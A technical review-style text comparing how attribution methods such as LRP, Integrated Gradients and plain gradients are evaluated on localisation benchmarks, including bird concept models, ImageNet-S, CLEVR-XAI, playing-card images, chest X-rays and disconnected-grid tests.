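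The larger disc may be the better model here. The PyTorch Concepts loader crops a 299-pixel square from the middle of each test photograph without shrinking the photograph first, so the bird stays the same size in a smaller frame. A 500×375-pixel photograph loses about half its area, sometimes including the bird's tail or beak.

With this crop, a program that didn't convert the annotated points of a 500×375 photograph would misplace each one by about 107 pixels, which is as large as the average distance. Furby and colleagues don't describe the conversion, but their code is public, and anyone repeating the test should check this step first.

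From the average distance of 100 pixels, Furby and colleagues cautiously conclude in the paper that a peak so far from the annotated point could still be outside the concept. On their poster for the same work, they go further, concluding that the distances are too large for the model to be focusing on the correct features. An average can't show that, because if peaks on the wing were 30 pixels from the click and all other peaks were 140 pixels away, an average of 100 would still leave 36% of the peaks on the wing.

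An overall distance of 100 pixels could occur whether the peaks usually fell on the eye or were scattered over the bird. The distances for separate parts could help distinguish the two. The eye was often the most positive or most negative area in the LRP maps. If the peak usually fell there, the distances for the crown, forehead and beak should be short and those for the tail and legs long. Similar distances for all the parts would mean that the peaks were scattered.

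### What the pictures add

The maps that Furby and colleagues printed are better evidence that the concepts had no separate locations. In a photograph of a Bewick's wren, the independent model gave "brown crown" a probability of 0.9973 and "pointed wings" 0.9980, and the two maps looked much alike. Concepts with similar predictions often had similar maps. In some photographs, the same areas counted for a concept predicted as present and against one predicted as absent. A network that recognises the species and then predicts the concepts that go with it would produce maps like these, since the same evidence would raise the scores of some concepts and lower others.

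The models also predicted concepts for parts that were out of view. For example, they predicted "bill shorter than head" for a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow whose bill was not visible. This prediction must have been based on something other than the bill, regardless of what the maps highlight.

A joint model's map for "dagger-shaped bill" did highlight the bill in a photograph of an elegant tern, but so did its maps for other concepts in that photograph. Furby and colleagues warn that someone who saw only the bill map might conclude that the model had learned what a bill is. The distance test would have the same problem, because it would give the bill map a good score without checking whether the peak moved for other concepts.

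LRP rules can themselves make maps look alike, which would weaken this evidence. Furby tested this on a photograph of people in canoes with a bridge behind them. With different rules at different depths, the bridge counted in favour of "suspension bridge" and the people in canoes counted against it, and the reverse was true for "canoe". So his mixture of rules can separate two outputs when the network does. However, this was one photograph with two well-separated objects, and neighbouring parts of a small bird are harder to tell apart.

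### A ranking that needs a known answer

Furby and colleagues suggest using the distance to rank either map methods or models. Ranking methods requires knowing that the network used the annotated part, while ranking models requires knowing that the maps are faithful. They knew neither for the birds, but used the same distances for both purposes. They preferred LRP to IG because LRP's peaks were closer, and they doubted the network because even LRP's peaks were far away.

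Their doubts about the network undermine the ranking of the methods. They suggest that class-level labels let the network predict a concept from any part of the bird. If so, the most accurate map for "brown tail" might well peak on the head, and a map that peaked closer to the tail would score better but be less accurate. For many parts, a method that always peaked in the middle of the body would also get a shorter distance than the accurate map, as the last row of the table suggests.

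The choice of image–concept pairs could also have affected the ranking. Furby and colleagues don't say whether they scored only concepts that the network predicted as present. Most concepts are absent from any given bird, so absent concepts would have dominated the average if all were included. An absent concept has a negative score, and LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 can then reverse the signs in the map, which affects LRP's peaks but not the gradient's.

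Furby repeats the 2023 comparison in his thesis almost word for word, including the explanation that LRP filters out noise, without correcting anything. He also uses pictures of playing cards to follow up the 2023 paper's suggestion that class-level labels caused the problem. LRP maps did point to the right card when each picture had its own labels. The cards would have been better for comparing the three methods, because there is more reason to believe that the network used the marked card, but he reports the three-way comparison only for the birds.

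Some later summaries omit the original doubt about the methods. In their 2024 paper, Furby and colleagues write that the 2021 and 2023 studies found that the networks did not predict concepts from meaningful input features. But Margeloiu and colleagues had left open whether the maps could show that, and the distances measured in 2023 could not settle the question.

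## Comparisons on boxes and masks

Whole objects make a safer test of attribution methods than bird parts, because a network that recognises a dog probably uses the dog's pixels, though it may also use the lawn. Several datasets also have masks that show which pixels the dog covers.

### Photographs with pixel masks

*Playing the Network Backward* compares attribution methods on three networks that sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes: VGG-16, the deeper convolutional network ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The photographs come from 50 classes of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel masks. The researchers tried 2,021 settings in all, chose each method's settings on 50 photographs, one per class, and then scored them once on 565 others. Every score has a 95% confidence interval from resampling the test photographs, and the significance tests correct for the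 number of comparisons.

All scores use absolute relevance. Besides mass accuracy and the pointing game, the paper reports the share of the 1,000 pixels with the highest relevance that lie in the mask. This differs slightly from rank accuracy because the number of pixels is fixed, at about 2% of the image, regardless of the object's size.

| Method | VGG-16, mass | VGG-16, pointing | ResNet-50, mass | ResNet-50, pointing | ViT-B/16, mass | ViT-B/16, pointing |
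|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.481 | 0.556 | 0.411 | 0.361 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.533 | 0.782 | 0.549 | 0.789 | 0.517 | 0.706 |
| IG, black reference | 0.550 | 0.770 | 0.510 | 0.635 | 0.458 | 0.513 |
| LRP-ε | 0.613 | 0.832 | 0.603 | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.834 |
| LRP-γ | 0.601 | 0.692 | 0.711 | 0.842 | 0.644 | 0.873 |
| AttnLRP | | | | | 0.644 | 0.855 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.619 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.752 | 0.509 | 0.724 |
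| The paper's own method | 0.685 | 0.736 | 0.719 | 0.763 | 0.711 | 0.825 |

On ViT-B/16, LRP-γ and AttnLRP put 64% of their relevance on the object, compared with 46% for IG and 41% for the plain gradient. The plain gradient's peak missed the object in almost two thirds of the photographs. The confidence intervals are about ±0.02 for mass accuracy and ±0.03 to ±0.04 for the pointing game.

A map of pure noise would score about the same on all three measures. The plain gradient nearly does so on ViT-B/16, scoring 0.411 for mass accuracy, 0.361 in the pointing game and 0.386 for the 1,000 highest-valued pixels. The paper's tables have no row for a uniform map or a fixed central point, so they rank the methods without showing how far each one is above chance.

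On VGG-16 the methods are much closer together, and LRP-γ's peak hits the object less often than the gradient's. Stray pixels explain much of this. Averaging each map over cells of 16×16 pixels before looking for the peak raised LRP-γ's hit rate on VGG-16 from 0.692 to 0.908, but the gradient's only from 0.738 to 0.812. A cell counts as a hit if any of its pixels is in the mask, which helps every method but doesn't explain why LRP-γ gained about three times as much. On ViT-B/16 the gradient hardly improved, from 0.361 to 0.382, so there it puts relevance in the wrong place over whole patches.

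KernelSHAP's pointing score depends heavily on how ties are treated. The method divides the photograph into about 80 segments, covers random sets of them, and estimates each segment's effect on the output. Every pixel in a segment gets the same score. On ViT-B/16 it had the highest pointing score, 0.961, but a median of 1,031 pixels shared the highest value, and a hit required only one of them to be in the mask. When one of the tied pixels was drawn at random instead, the score fell to 0.833, below LRP-γ and AttnLRP. LIME, which also scores segments, fell from 0.972 to 0.826 on VGG-16 and from 0.926 to 0.729 on ResNet-50.

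### Sharpening LRP

The paper's own method modifies LRP-αβ. The researchers describe the backward pass as a game in which two players route relevance down through the network, and this description suggests new ways of adjusting the rule. The most important is a temperature τ. Leaving aside the bias and the stabilising constant, a neuron now divides its positive relevance in the proportions

$$\frac{(z_{ij}^+)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{i'} (z_{i'j}^+)^{1/\tau}}.$$

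With τ = 1, this is ordinary LRP-αβ. For ViT-B/16, the researchers chose τ = 0.4, which raises every contribution to the power 2.5. If one input contributes 2 and another 1, the first then receives 85% of the relevance instead of 67%. Over many layers, relevance concentrates on a few strong paths. On the transformer, a second change reduces the weight of patches whose attention is most sensitive to noise in the input.

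This method has the highest mass accuracy in all three networks, and its lead is significant in each. On VGG-16, however, sharpening raised mass accuracy from 0.619 to 0.685 but lowered the pointing score from 0.759 to 0.736 and the share of the 1,000 highest pixels that fall in the mask from 0.691 to 0.673. Squaring a map's values has a similar effect. On ViT-B/16 the pointing score also rose, from 0.724 to 0.825, so the peaks did improve there, though LRP-γ's peaks were still better.

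The researchers then tested whether their settings suited only ImageNet-S. They used 2,743 pairs of an image and an object class from Pascal VOC 2012, kept their own method's settings, and retuned every other method on separate VOC photographs. This gave the other methods an advantage, but the researchers' method still had the highest mass accuracy on ViT-B/16.

| Method, ViT-B/16 on Pascal VOC | Mass accuracy | Pointing game |
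|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.295 | 0.360 |
| IG, black reference | 0.292 | 0.388 |
| LRP-γ | 0.403 | 0.591 |
| AttnLRP | 0.404 | 0.602 |
| TIBAV | 0.413 | 0.729 |
| The paper's own method | 0.459 | 0.562 |

TIBAV combines attention weights with gradients and relevance. It gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so the tie rule inflates its pointing result. On ImageNet-S, that result drops from 0.878 to 0.784 when one of the tied pixels is picked at random.

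On VOC, LRP keeps its lead over the gradient, but IG loses most of its lead. All the methods have lower mass accuracy on VOC than on ImageNet-S, partly because the network has no output for most of the VOC classes. For an image of a horse, for example, the maps explain the score for "sorrel", the nearest ImageNet class. If the horse is grey, it isn't clear where the evidence for "sorrel" should be.

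### Synthetic scenes with exact masks

A classifier can recognise a cow partly by the grass around it, so with photographs there is always some doubt about whether the background matters. Arras and colleagues had already removed most of that doubt in CLEVR-XAI, published in 2020. Their scenes contain 3 to 10 coloured shapes at random positions on a plain grey surface, often close together or partly hidden. Changing the question the network has to answer changes which object matters, while the picture stays the same.

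The main test has 39,761 questions about a single shape, and the network answered 98.2% of them correctly. Arras and colleagues scored only the maps for correct answers. One wrong answer shows why. When asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown", and every method's map had a mass accuracy of zero on the ball because the relevance was on a small brown cylinder.

The average target covers 2.6% of the image, so a uniform map would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. The table gives the scores for the target alone and for all the objects in the scene combined.

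| Method | Mass, target | Rank, target | Mass, all objects | Rank, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| IG, average-colour reference | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

IG puts slightly more of its relevance on objects than LRP does, but it puts 26% of its total relevance on the wrong objects, compared with 11% for LRP. The plain gradient puts 17% on the wrong objects and another 34% on the empty background.

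IG's result depends heavily on the reference input. With a black reference, its mass and rank accuracy on the target both drop to 0.27, below the plain gradient. The grey background differs from black everywhere but is close to the average colour of these scenes, so the average-colour reference makes IG's factor $x_i - x'_i$ almost zero there. IG would then give the background almost no relevance even if the network had used it, which largely explains its score of 0.97 for all objects. The score for the target is more informative because all the objects differ from grey.

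The scores also depend on how the three colour channels are combined. Adding the squares of the three values gave the best mass accuracy (for IG, after setting negative values to zero), and taking the largest absolute value gave the best rank accuracy. Arras and colleagues do not report scores for the other seven ways of combining the channels, so the size of the effect in their data is unknown. Squaring can change mass accuracy a great deal, however. In the earlier example of a wing that covers 8% of the image, it would raise mass accuracy from 0.47 to 0.90. LRP's 0.85 is therefore not comparable with the 0.644 from the ImageNet-S test, which used absolute values without squaring.

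Target size also affects mass accuracy. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, about 6% of the image, the gradient's mass accuracy rises from 0.49 to 0.82 and LRP's from 0.85 to 0.91. Most of LRP's advantage in mass accuracy therefore comes from small or partly hidden objects. LRP's rank accuracy is still clearly higher, at 0.73 compared with 0.55 for the gradient.

All these scores rest on the assumption that the network used the target. For questions about colour this is almost certain, because the colour appears nowhere else. Arras and colleagues repeated the test on only those questions and found nearly the same values: 0.87 for LRP, 0.70 for IG and 0.49 for the gradient. Much higher scores for colour than for shape would have been a concern, because a network can also judge shape from a shadow, and the masks leave out shadows.

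### Fair tuning

Arras and colleagues used the scoring masks to choose each method's settings and its way of combining the colour channels. Someone explaining a new network has no masks to tune on, so these scores are upper limits. Poorly chosen settings can lower a score substantially. SmoothGrad did best with 300 noisy copies and a noise level of 5% of the pixel range. With at most 100 copies and at least 10% noise, as its inventors recommend, it lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy and was little better than the plain gradient.

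The tuned methods ranked in the same order on more complex questions, which involve several objects. These questions used the same images, and the methods kept the settings chosen on the simple questions. Mass accuracy on the objects that each question singles out was 0.82 for LRP, 0.67 for IG and 0.45 for the gradient.

Tuning on separate photographs, as in the ImageNet-S test, avoids inflated scores but does not give every method an equal chance. On ViT-B/16, the researchers tried 672 settings for their own method, 15 for LRP-γ, 11 for AttnLRP and 4 for IG. The four IG settings all used a black reference and differed only in the number of steps, which has little effect once the sum is accurate. Given the CLEVR-XAI results, the reference was the setting most worth varying. IG's scores on photographs may therefore be too low, although photographs lack the uniform background that a better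 reference could cancel.

Tuning mattered almost as much as the choice of method. On ViT-B/16, the paper's own method scored 0.20 higher in mass accuracy than LRP-αβ with its standard settings. The gap between the plain gradient and LRP-γ was 0.23.

Fifty validation photographs are also too few to separate similar settings reliably. A hit rate of 75% on 50 photographs has a standard error of about 6 points, so which of two similar settings scores higher can depend on chance. This seems to have happened with LRP-γ on VGG-16. The setting with the best localisation on the validation photographs scored 0.601 for mass accuracy and 0.692 in the pointing game on the test photographs. A second setting, which the researchers chose for faithfulness, scored 0.615 and 0.793. Anyone who looked only at the first setting would conclude that LRP-γ has worse peaks than the gradient on this network.

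A fairer design would give each method a similar number of trials to tune the choice that matters most for it: the reference for IG, the rules for LRP and the noise for SmoothGrad. It would also report each method's score at the default setting, as *Playing the Network Backward* does for LRP-αβ, because most users will never tune anything.

### Verbs and rainfall

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran a localisation test on text. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", so a map that explains the choice of "are" over "is" should highlight "keys". They took about 29,000 natural sentences, found the subject of each verb with an automatic parser, and explained the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. The main measure is a pointing game in which a sentence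 counts as a hit if either of the two tokens (words or pieces of words) that score highest on the map belongs to the subject.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT2-small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| ALTI-Logit | | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Plain gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

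ALTI-Logit splits the output score among the attention layers and traces each share back to the input tokens, without following it through the feed-forward layers. AttnLRP is best or joint best on BERT and best on Llama, while ALTI-Logit is best on GPT2. The three larger models from the same families gave similar results. The plain gradient matches AttnLRP on BERT-base but is barely better than chance on Llama. In their 2025 paper, Arras and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why the model families differ so much, even though their components are mostly similar.

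The ranking of methods also depends on the measure here. On GPT2-small, CP-LRP has the highest mass accuracy, 0.367 against 0.342 for ALTI-Logit, despite a much lower pointing score. The comparison excludes IG because it needs a reference, which a user without annotations has no way to choose.

The study in which IG came out best, *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), tested faithfulness instead of location. Its network predicts rainfall over Korea up to six hours ahead from radar images. To choose an attribution method, the researchers removed the most relevant parts of the input step by step, according to each method's map, and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse. The forecasts got worse fastest with IG. Because the test used no annotated regions, it cannot show whether the relevance was in a place that a forecaster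 would have marked.

Kim and colleagues came closer to a localisation test when they showed IG maps of selected storms to weather experts. For one storm, the relevance lay where moist air from two seas meets along the Taebaek mountains, which matches the physics. For a monsoon front, relevance was high along the edge of the radar's range. They consider this an artefact and suggest that the rain was moving in from outside the range. If so, the network may well have used the edge, and a faithful map would have failed a comparison with a mask drawn around the visible rain clouds.

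Radar images may also suit IG better than photographs do, because zero in a radar image means no rain, while black in a photograph is just another colour.

### Why the rankings differ

"LRP" refers to quite different methods in these studies. In CLEVR-XAI, the best version used α = 1, β = 0 in every hidden layer, and LRP-ε throughout the network performed very poorly. On VGG-16, LRP-ε throughout the network was among the best versions. The size of ε probably explains part of this difference. Arras and colleagues set it to 0.001 in CLEVR-XAI, which makes the rule almost the same as gradient times input in a ReLU network, and gradient times input also did badly there. On VGG-16, ε was 0.5, which absorbs much of the relevance of weakly active neurons. The two values are not strictly comparable, because the effect of ε depends on the size of the activations. But Nyiri and Gibaru also found LRP-0,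 which has no ε, unusable on VGG-16 because the pixels with the highest relevance were scattered over the picture.

On ResNet-50, raising ε from 0.5 to 2 increased LRP-ε's mass accuracy from 0.603 to 0.637 but lowered its pointing score from 0.775 to 0.699.

LRP with α = 1, β = 0 succeeded in CLEVR-XAI even though Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that this kind of rule gives nearly the same map for every output. In CLEVR-XAI the question enters the network before the final layers and changes which neurons are active, so even a rule that ignores the chosen output can highlight the right object. A concept bottleneck model receives no question, and all its concepts share one set of features for each photograph, so only the choice of output can make the map for "brown wing" differ from the map for "brown breast". LRP's best version from CLEVR-XAI could therefore be a poor choice for birds.

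Architecture affects the plain gradient most. Its pointing score falls from 0.738 on VGG-16 to 0.556 on ResNet-50 and 0.361 on ViT-B/16, while the best LRP version stays between 0.83 and 0.87. LRP's results on the transformer depend on a special treatment of attention. When the researchers used ordinary gradients inside the attention layers of their own method, its mass accuracy fell from 0.711 to 0.624.

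Taking absolute values probably favored the gradient over IG and LRP on photographs, because it can turn a strongly negative background pixel into the peak of an IG or LRP map. The gradient still came last or nearly last on mass accuracy. In the language test, Arras and colleagues tried a measure based only on signs, which counts a token as correct if its relevance is positive within the subject or not positive outside it. CP-LRP and AttnLRP scored between 0.23 and 0.45, worse than the 0.50 of random scores. They gave positive relevance to many words outside the subject, even when their highest scores were on the subject.

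Which method scores best also depends on the measure, even when the maps are the same. On VGG-16, the paper's own method has the highest mass accuracy, while Grad-CAM is best on the 1,000 highest pixels. LIME is best in the pointing game, but LRP-ε is best if a single tied pixel counts. In Dabkowski and Gal's box test, where stray pixels strongly affect the score, LRP did worse than the gradient.

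There is also reason for some caution about where the evidence comes from. The ImageNet-S, CLEVR-XAI and language tests all come from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, and Wojciech Samek, a co-author of the original LRP paper, co-wrote the last two. Researchers who know LRP well are more likely to think of the right rules for it than of the right reference for IG, even though the tests are carefully designed and the ImageNet-S test used a fixed procedure to tune every method.

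### Do gradients still match LRP?

In the bird study, LRP and the plain gradient had about the same average distance from the annotated point. That result holds only for networks of the same type. On VGG-16 without blurring, LRP's pointing scores range from 0.692 to 0.832 depending on the rule and settings, and the gradient scores 0.738. The test did not include Furby and colleagues' mixture of rules, and their network had batch normalisation, so the mixture's score could fall anywhere in that range. With averaging over cells of 16×16 pixels, LRP-ε and LRP-γ both score about 9 points higher than the gradient, which suggests that even on VGG-16 LRP is better at finding the general area.

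The tie disappears on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, where the best LRP version beats the plain gradient in the pointing game by 29 and 51 points, respectively. Choosing plain gradients for a transformer because of the bird result would be a serious mistake.

IG did poorly on birds, but on ImageNet-S it beat the gradient in every network and on every measure, by 3 points in the pointing game on VGG-16 and 15 on ViT-B/16. No noise was added to IG there, which fits the suspicion that noise spoiled its peaks in the bird study. Results on CLEVR-XAI show that an unsuitable reference can also make IG score below the gradient, and Furby and colleagues did not report which reference they used.

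The ImageNet-S masks cover whole objects, so these scores measure whether a map highlights the bird, and a map could score well without separating the wing from the breast. CLEVR-XAI is closer to a test of that separation, because each scene contains several objects and only one of them determines the answer to the question. LRP's lead over the gradient on CLEVR-XAI was largest for small targets, and bird parts are small. LRP should therefore probably have had the shorter distances if the bird network had relied on the right part each time.

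## Telling a bad map from a model that looks elsewhere

If a network predicts "brown wing" from the bird's eye, a faithful map will highlight the eye instead of the wing. The distances measured on bird images therefore could not show whether the maps were wrong or the network was using the wrong part of the image, and measuring more distances wouldn't have helped.

Researchers have to change the training data, the photograph or the network to tell the two cases apart. Changing the training data so that only one region is useful gives indirect evidence, because an accurate network has then probably used that region. Changing the photograph shows directly what the score depends on. Changing the network can guarantee that some pixels have no influence, but it often produces a network that nobody would otherwise build.

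### Playing cards

In 2024, Furby and colleagues followed up their bird study with computer-generated pictures of playing cards. Each picture shows three cards in a row on a random background, and the cards' size, rotation and position vary. The concepts are the cards, such as "four of clubs", and the class is the hand in three-card poker. They made three sets of 10,000 pictures and trained five VGG-11 networks on each.

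| Set | How the cards are chosen | Concept accuracy | Positive relevance on the right card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cards | At random from all 52 | 99.93% | Mostly 70–80% |
| Poker cards | So that all hands are equally common | 99.91% | Mostly 70–80% |
| Class-level poker cards | One fixed triplet for each of six hands | 99.99% | Scattered, mostly low |

The pictures are a fair test of the map. The cards are random, so the rest of each picture gives almost no clue to whether the four of clubs is there. A network that always answered "absent" would be right 94% of the time, so one that reaches 99.93% must be using the card itself.

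The mixture of LRP rules was almost the same as in the bird study. The percentages count only the relevance that falls on the three cards, so an even spread would give each card 33%. Because they leave out the background, the correct card's share of the whole map could be lower. As a control, Furby and colleagues trained a network on the hands alone, without concept labels. Its maps put 30–40% on each card, close to an even spread.

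So the kind of LRP that missed the right part on birds does locate the card when the network has nothing else to use. This makes LRP a less likely cause of the bird result, though the cards are easier targets. They are large, separate and high-contrast, while the parts of a small bird touch each other. A 30-pixel error could leave the peak on the same card but move it from a bird's throat to its wing.

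IG also located the cards well in the examples that Furby and colleagues show, but they give no scores for it and did not test the plain gradient. They list the standard deviation of IG's added noise as 0, which would make this ordinary IG. Its good results on cards would then fit the suspicion that noise spoiled IG's peaks on birds, unless the 0 is a misprint for the 0.2 they used elsewhere.

Some correlation between concepts did not visibly harm the maps. Only 48 triplets make a straight flush, so each appears about 24 times in the training pictures for the poker set, yet the maps were as good as for random cards. Problems appeared when each hand always had the same three cards. The two and four of hearts then appear only together, so the network cannot learn from the labels which is which. This network had the highest concept accuracy of the three, so the problem could not be detected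 from accuracy.

The maps did find the right card for the four of clubs and the four of spades, each of which belongs to two hands that have no other card in common. But Furby and colleagues do not list the four of diamonds, the three of hearts or the five of diamonds among the successes, although each is also the only card common to all its hands. If a card appears with different cards in different hands, a network can learn to recognise that card, but it doesn't have to when recognising six fixed hands works just as well.

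The "five of clubs" map also put most of its relevance on the correct card. But the maps for "five of diamonds" and "ten of hearts" put most of their relevance on that same card, when they should have highlighted other cards. So the good score for "five of clubs" means little, as with the elegant tern's bill.

### Chest X-rays

Furby and colleagues then used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, with 13 findings such as "edema" and "fracture" as concepts. A program had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, and Furby and colleagues counted uncertain findings as present. Two radiologists had outlined the findings in a set of test images. Each concept's score was the share of positive relevance inside the outline, and even the best average was just under 40%.

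The X-ray and card scores are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the X-ray maps were half as good as the card maps. The X-ray score includes relevance anywhere in the image, and the X-ray maps were made with Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM combined with a modified gradient) instead of LRP. The X-ray networks were also much less accurate, getting about 75% of concepts right. The 40% score is hard to judge without knowing the size of the outlines. It would be a strong result for a pacemaker, but a uniform map might come close to it for a finding that fills both lungs.

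Furby and colleagues imitated class-level labels by keeping only X-rays with the most common combination of three, four or five findings. The maps for all the findings in an image then looked alike, while maps from the full collection differed from one finding to the next. This agrees with the results from the cards. However, the three reduced sets had 44,974, 21,760 and 636 images, so a lack of training data could also have contributed to the similarity.

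This difference is clearer in the pictures than in the scores. The networks with full data scored higher on "consolidation" and "atelectasis", but the class-level networks scored higher on "lung opacity". Furby and colleagues suggest that a network that uses one region for every finding gets a high score for whichever finding is there. The share of negative relevance inside the outlines was also almost the same as the share of positive relevance, so the maps barely distinguished evidence for a finding from evidence against it.

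### Changing the photograph

The card experiment shows what networks tend to learn from certain data, but it can't show what a particular bird network uses. Raman and colleagues test trained networks directly by changing pixels and recording how far a concept's predicted probability moves. Their first measure, locality leakage, looks for the most damaging change outside the concept's region:

$$\text{Leakage} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'}\ \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|, \qquad x'_a = x_a \ \text{ for every pixel } a \text{ in } \mathcal{L}_j(x).$$

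Here $g_j$ is the predicted probability of concept $j$, and $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$ is the concept's region in image $x$. An optimiser searches for the altered image $x'$. Locality intervention instead uses real images with the same label for the concept and selects the one whose prediction differs most. Locality masking compares the effect of covering the concept's own region with the effect of covering an unrelated concept's region.

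They first tried this on artificial scenes in which each position holds a triangle or a square, independently of the others. Networks with three to seven layers all reached perfect accuracy, but their leakage was at least 0.4, and above 0.9 for every seven-layer network. Leakage increased with depth even when the number of parameters or the receptive field (the area of the image that a neuron can respond to) stayed the same.

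That sounds damning, but the masking results for a seven-layer network suggest otherwise. Its leakage was 1.000, yet covering the named shape changed the prediction by 0.500 on average, and covering another shape changed it by only 0.052. A change of 0.5 is what complete dependence on the named shape would give. With the shape covered, the network can only output some fixed probability $p$ for "square". Half of the covered shapes were squares, with a probability of 1 before, and half were triangles, with a probability of 0, so the average change is

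$$\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12\,p = 0.5.$$

On ordinary pictures, this network relied almost entirely on the right shape, although an optimiser could override that shape by changing pixels elsewhere. High leakage shows that outside pixels can change a score, but they may not normally do so. A faithful map of an ordinary picture should agree with the masking result.

Raman and colleagues also applied masking to the bird photographs and to COCO, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. Besides the standard concept bottleneck model, they tested three later designs. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector, ProbCBM adds uncertainty to that vector, and label-free models use concepts from a language model instead of human labels.

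| Model | Birds, own part covered | Birds, unrelated part covered | COCO, own object covered | COCO, unrelated object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 | | |

For the birds, covering the part named in the concept has almost the same effect as covering another part. This test uses no attribution map, so a fault in LRP or IG can't explain the result. If these networks barely depend on the wing for "brown wing", a faithful map should not be concentrated there.

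The average change of 0.113 is not as small as it looks. Most concepts are absent from any one bird, and hiding a part cannot lower the network's output much for a concept that is already absent. If a bird had 21 of the 112 concepts and the network switched to "absent" whenever the relevant part was hidden, the average change would be only 0.19. The comparison between the two masks is more reliable evidence than the size of the change, and it held when the masks were filled with the average colour instead of black.

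Raman and colleagues suggest that the newer designs may preserve locality better, because their leakage in the artificial scenes was lower: 0.724 for concept embeddings and 0.635 for ProbCBM. The masking results from the same scenes suggest otherwise. Covering the named shape changed the concept embedding model's prediction by 0.380, only slightly more than the 0.355 change from covering an unrelated shape. The standard network separated the two cases far better.

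Their intervention measure supports the lesson from the cards. Training on half of the available concept combinations, instead of a quarter, lowered it to 0.06 for scenes with eight shapes and to 0.14 for birds and COCO. On photographs, though, this measure is less specific than masking, because two birds with brown wings also differ in the wings themselves, so some of the change in prediction can come from inside the region.

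A mask might have little effect simply because it is too weak. Saralajew and colleagues provide a check on this. When they blurred the named part in bird photographs, a concept embedding model's probability for the concept fell by only 0.034, just 0.003 more than when they blurred an unrelated part. But the same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so it did remove information that the model was using.

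Covering a part also produces an odd picture, and the shape of the cover may itself be a clue. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a comparison of concept bottleneck models, avoids this in one test by using pictures of birds in which one attribute is replaced by another. The models generally failed to detect the new attribute and were poor at detecting that the old one was gone. They seem to have memorised the list of concepts for each species, in which case the evidence for "brown wing" could be anywhere on the bird.

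### Disconnecting part of the image

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) cut a network's connections to remove doubt about which part of an image it uses. Their test, DiFull, arranges four ImageNet photographs in a 2×2 grid. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier. The score for the top-left photograph therefore cannot depend on any pixel in the other three cells, so any relevance assigned to those cells is an error.

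A map's score is the share of its positive relevance that falls in the correct cell. A uniform map scores 0.25. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, so that the test can catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

The plain gradient, gradient times input, IG and LRP all scored close to 1, but Grad-CAM did not. It gives each feature map a single weight for the whole grid, so it highlighted both photographs of the class even though only one was connected.

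The gradient and IG are guaranteed a perfect score because changing a disconnected pixel never changes the output, so its derivative is zero at every point on IG's path. The test also doesn't measure where relevance falls within the correct cell. Rao and colleagues therefore call a good score necessary but not sufficient, and it isn't evidence that IG can locate a wing.

The same grids reveal more when the connections are left in place and the network can use all four photographs, each from a different class. At the pixel level, the gradient, gradient times input and IG spread their positive relevance almost evenly over the grid, while LRP put most of its relevance in the right cell. Some of this spread could be correct, since two breeds of dog share features and a photograph of one may add to the score for the other. But when Rao and colleagues applied a wide blur to the IG maps for VGG-19,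 IG's localization score rose above that of Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer.

Blurring a map doesn't change the network, so much of the original spread must have come from noise in the map. Averaging cancels positive and negative noise and leaves the weaker signal. This is clearly a bad map of a network that used roughly the right part of the image. However, blurring hardly helped gradient times input in networks with batch normalisation, which the 2023 bird network also had.

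LRP's success on the connected grids depended on its propagation rule. LRP-γ did poorly with γ at 0.01 or below, but it did well with γ at 0.25, as did the version that counts only positive contributions. Rao and colleagues think these last two work because they preserve the sign that relevance has near the output, where locating the right cell is easier. However, the resulting maps leave out negative contributions that the network used.

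Rao and colleagues also showed how to make LRP fail the disconnected test. Suppose a neuron in the top-left classifier receives positive contributions totalling 2 from its own cell. Two added neurons then sum the activations in the disconnected cells and pass the result to it, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. If the sum is 8, they contribute 8 and −8. These contributions cancel whatever the sum is, so the network's output stays the same for every image.

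With α = 1, β = 0, LRP counts only the positive contributions, 2 and 8, so it sends 80% of the relevance to cells that cannot affect the score. LRP-0 gives the two extra neurons opposite amounts of relevance, which cancel further down, and the gradient and IG don't change. This artificial example shows that a popular LRP rule can highlight pixels with no influence, so an LRP peak in the wrong place does not prove that the network used that place.

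### Bird concepts without an attribution method

Unlike DiFull, BagNet-33, the patch-limited network that Saralajew and colleagues used, shows where the evidence for a concept such as a wing or tail lies. It compares every patch of the photograph with a learned vector for the concept, and only the closest match determines the concept's score. The position of that patch is therefore the true location of the evidence, and it is known without using an attribution method.

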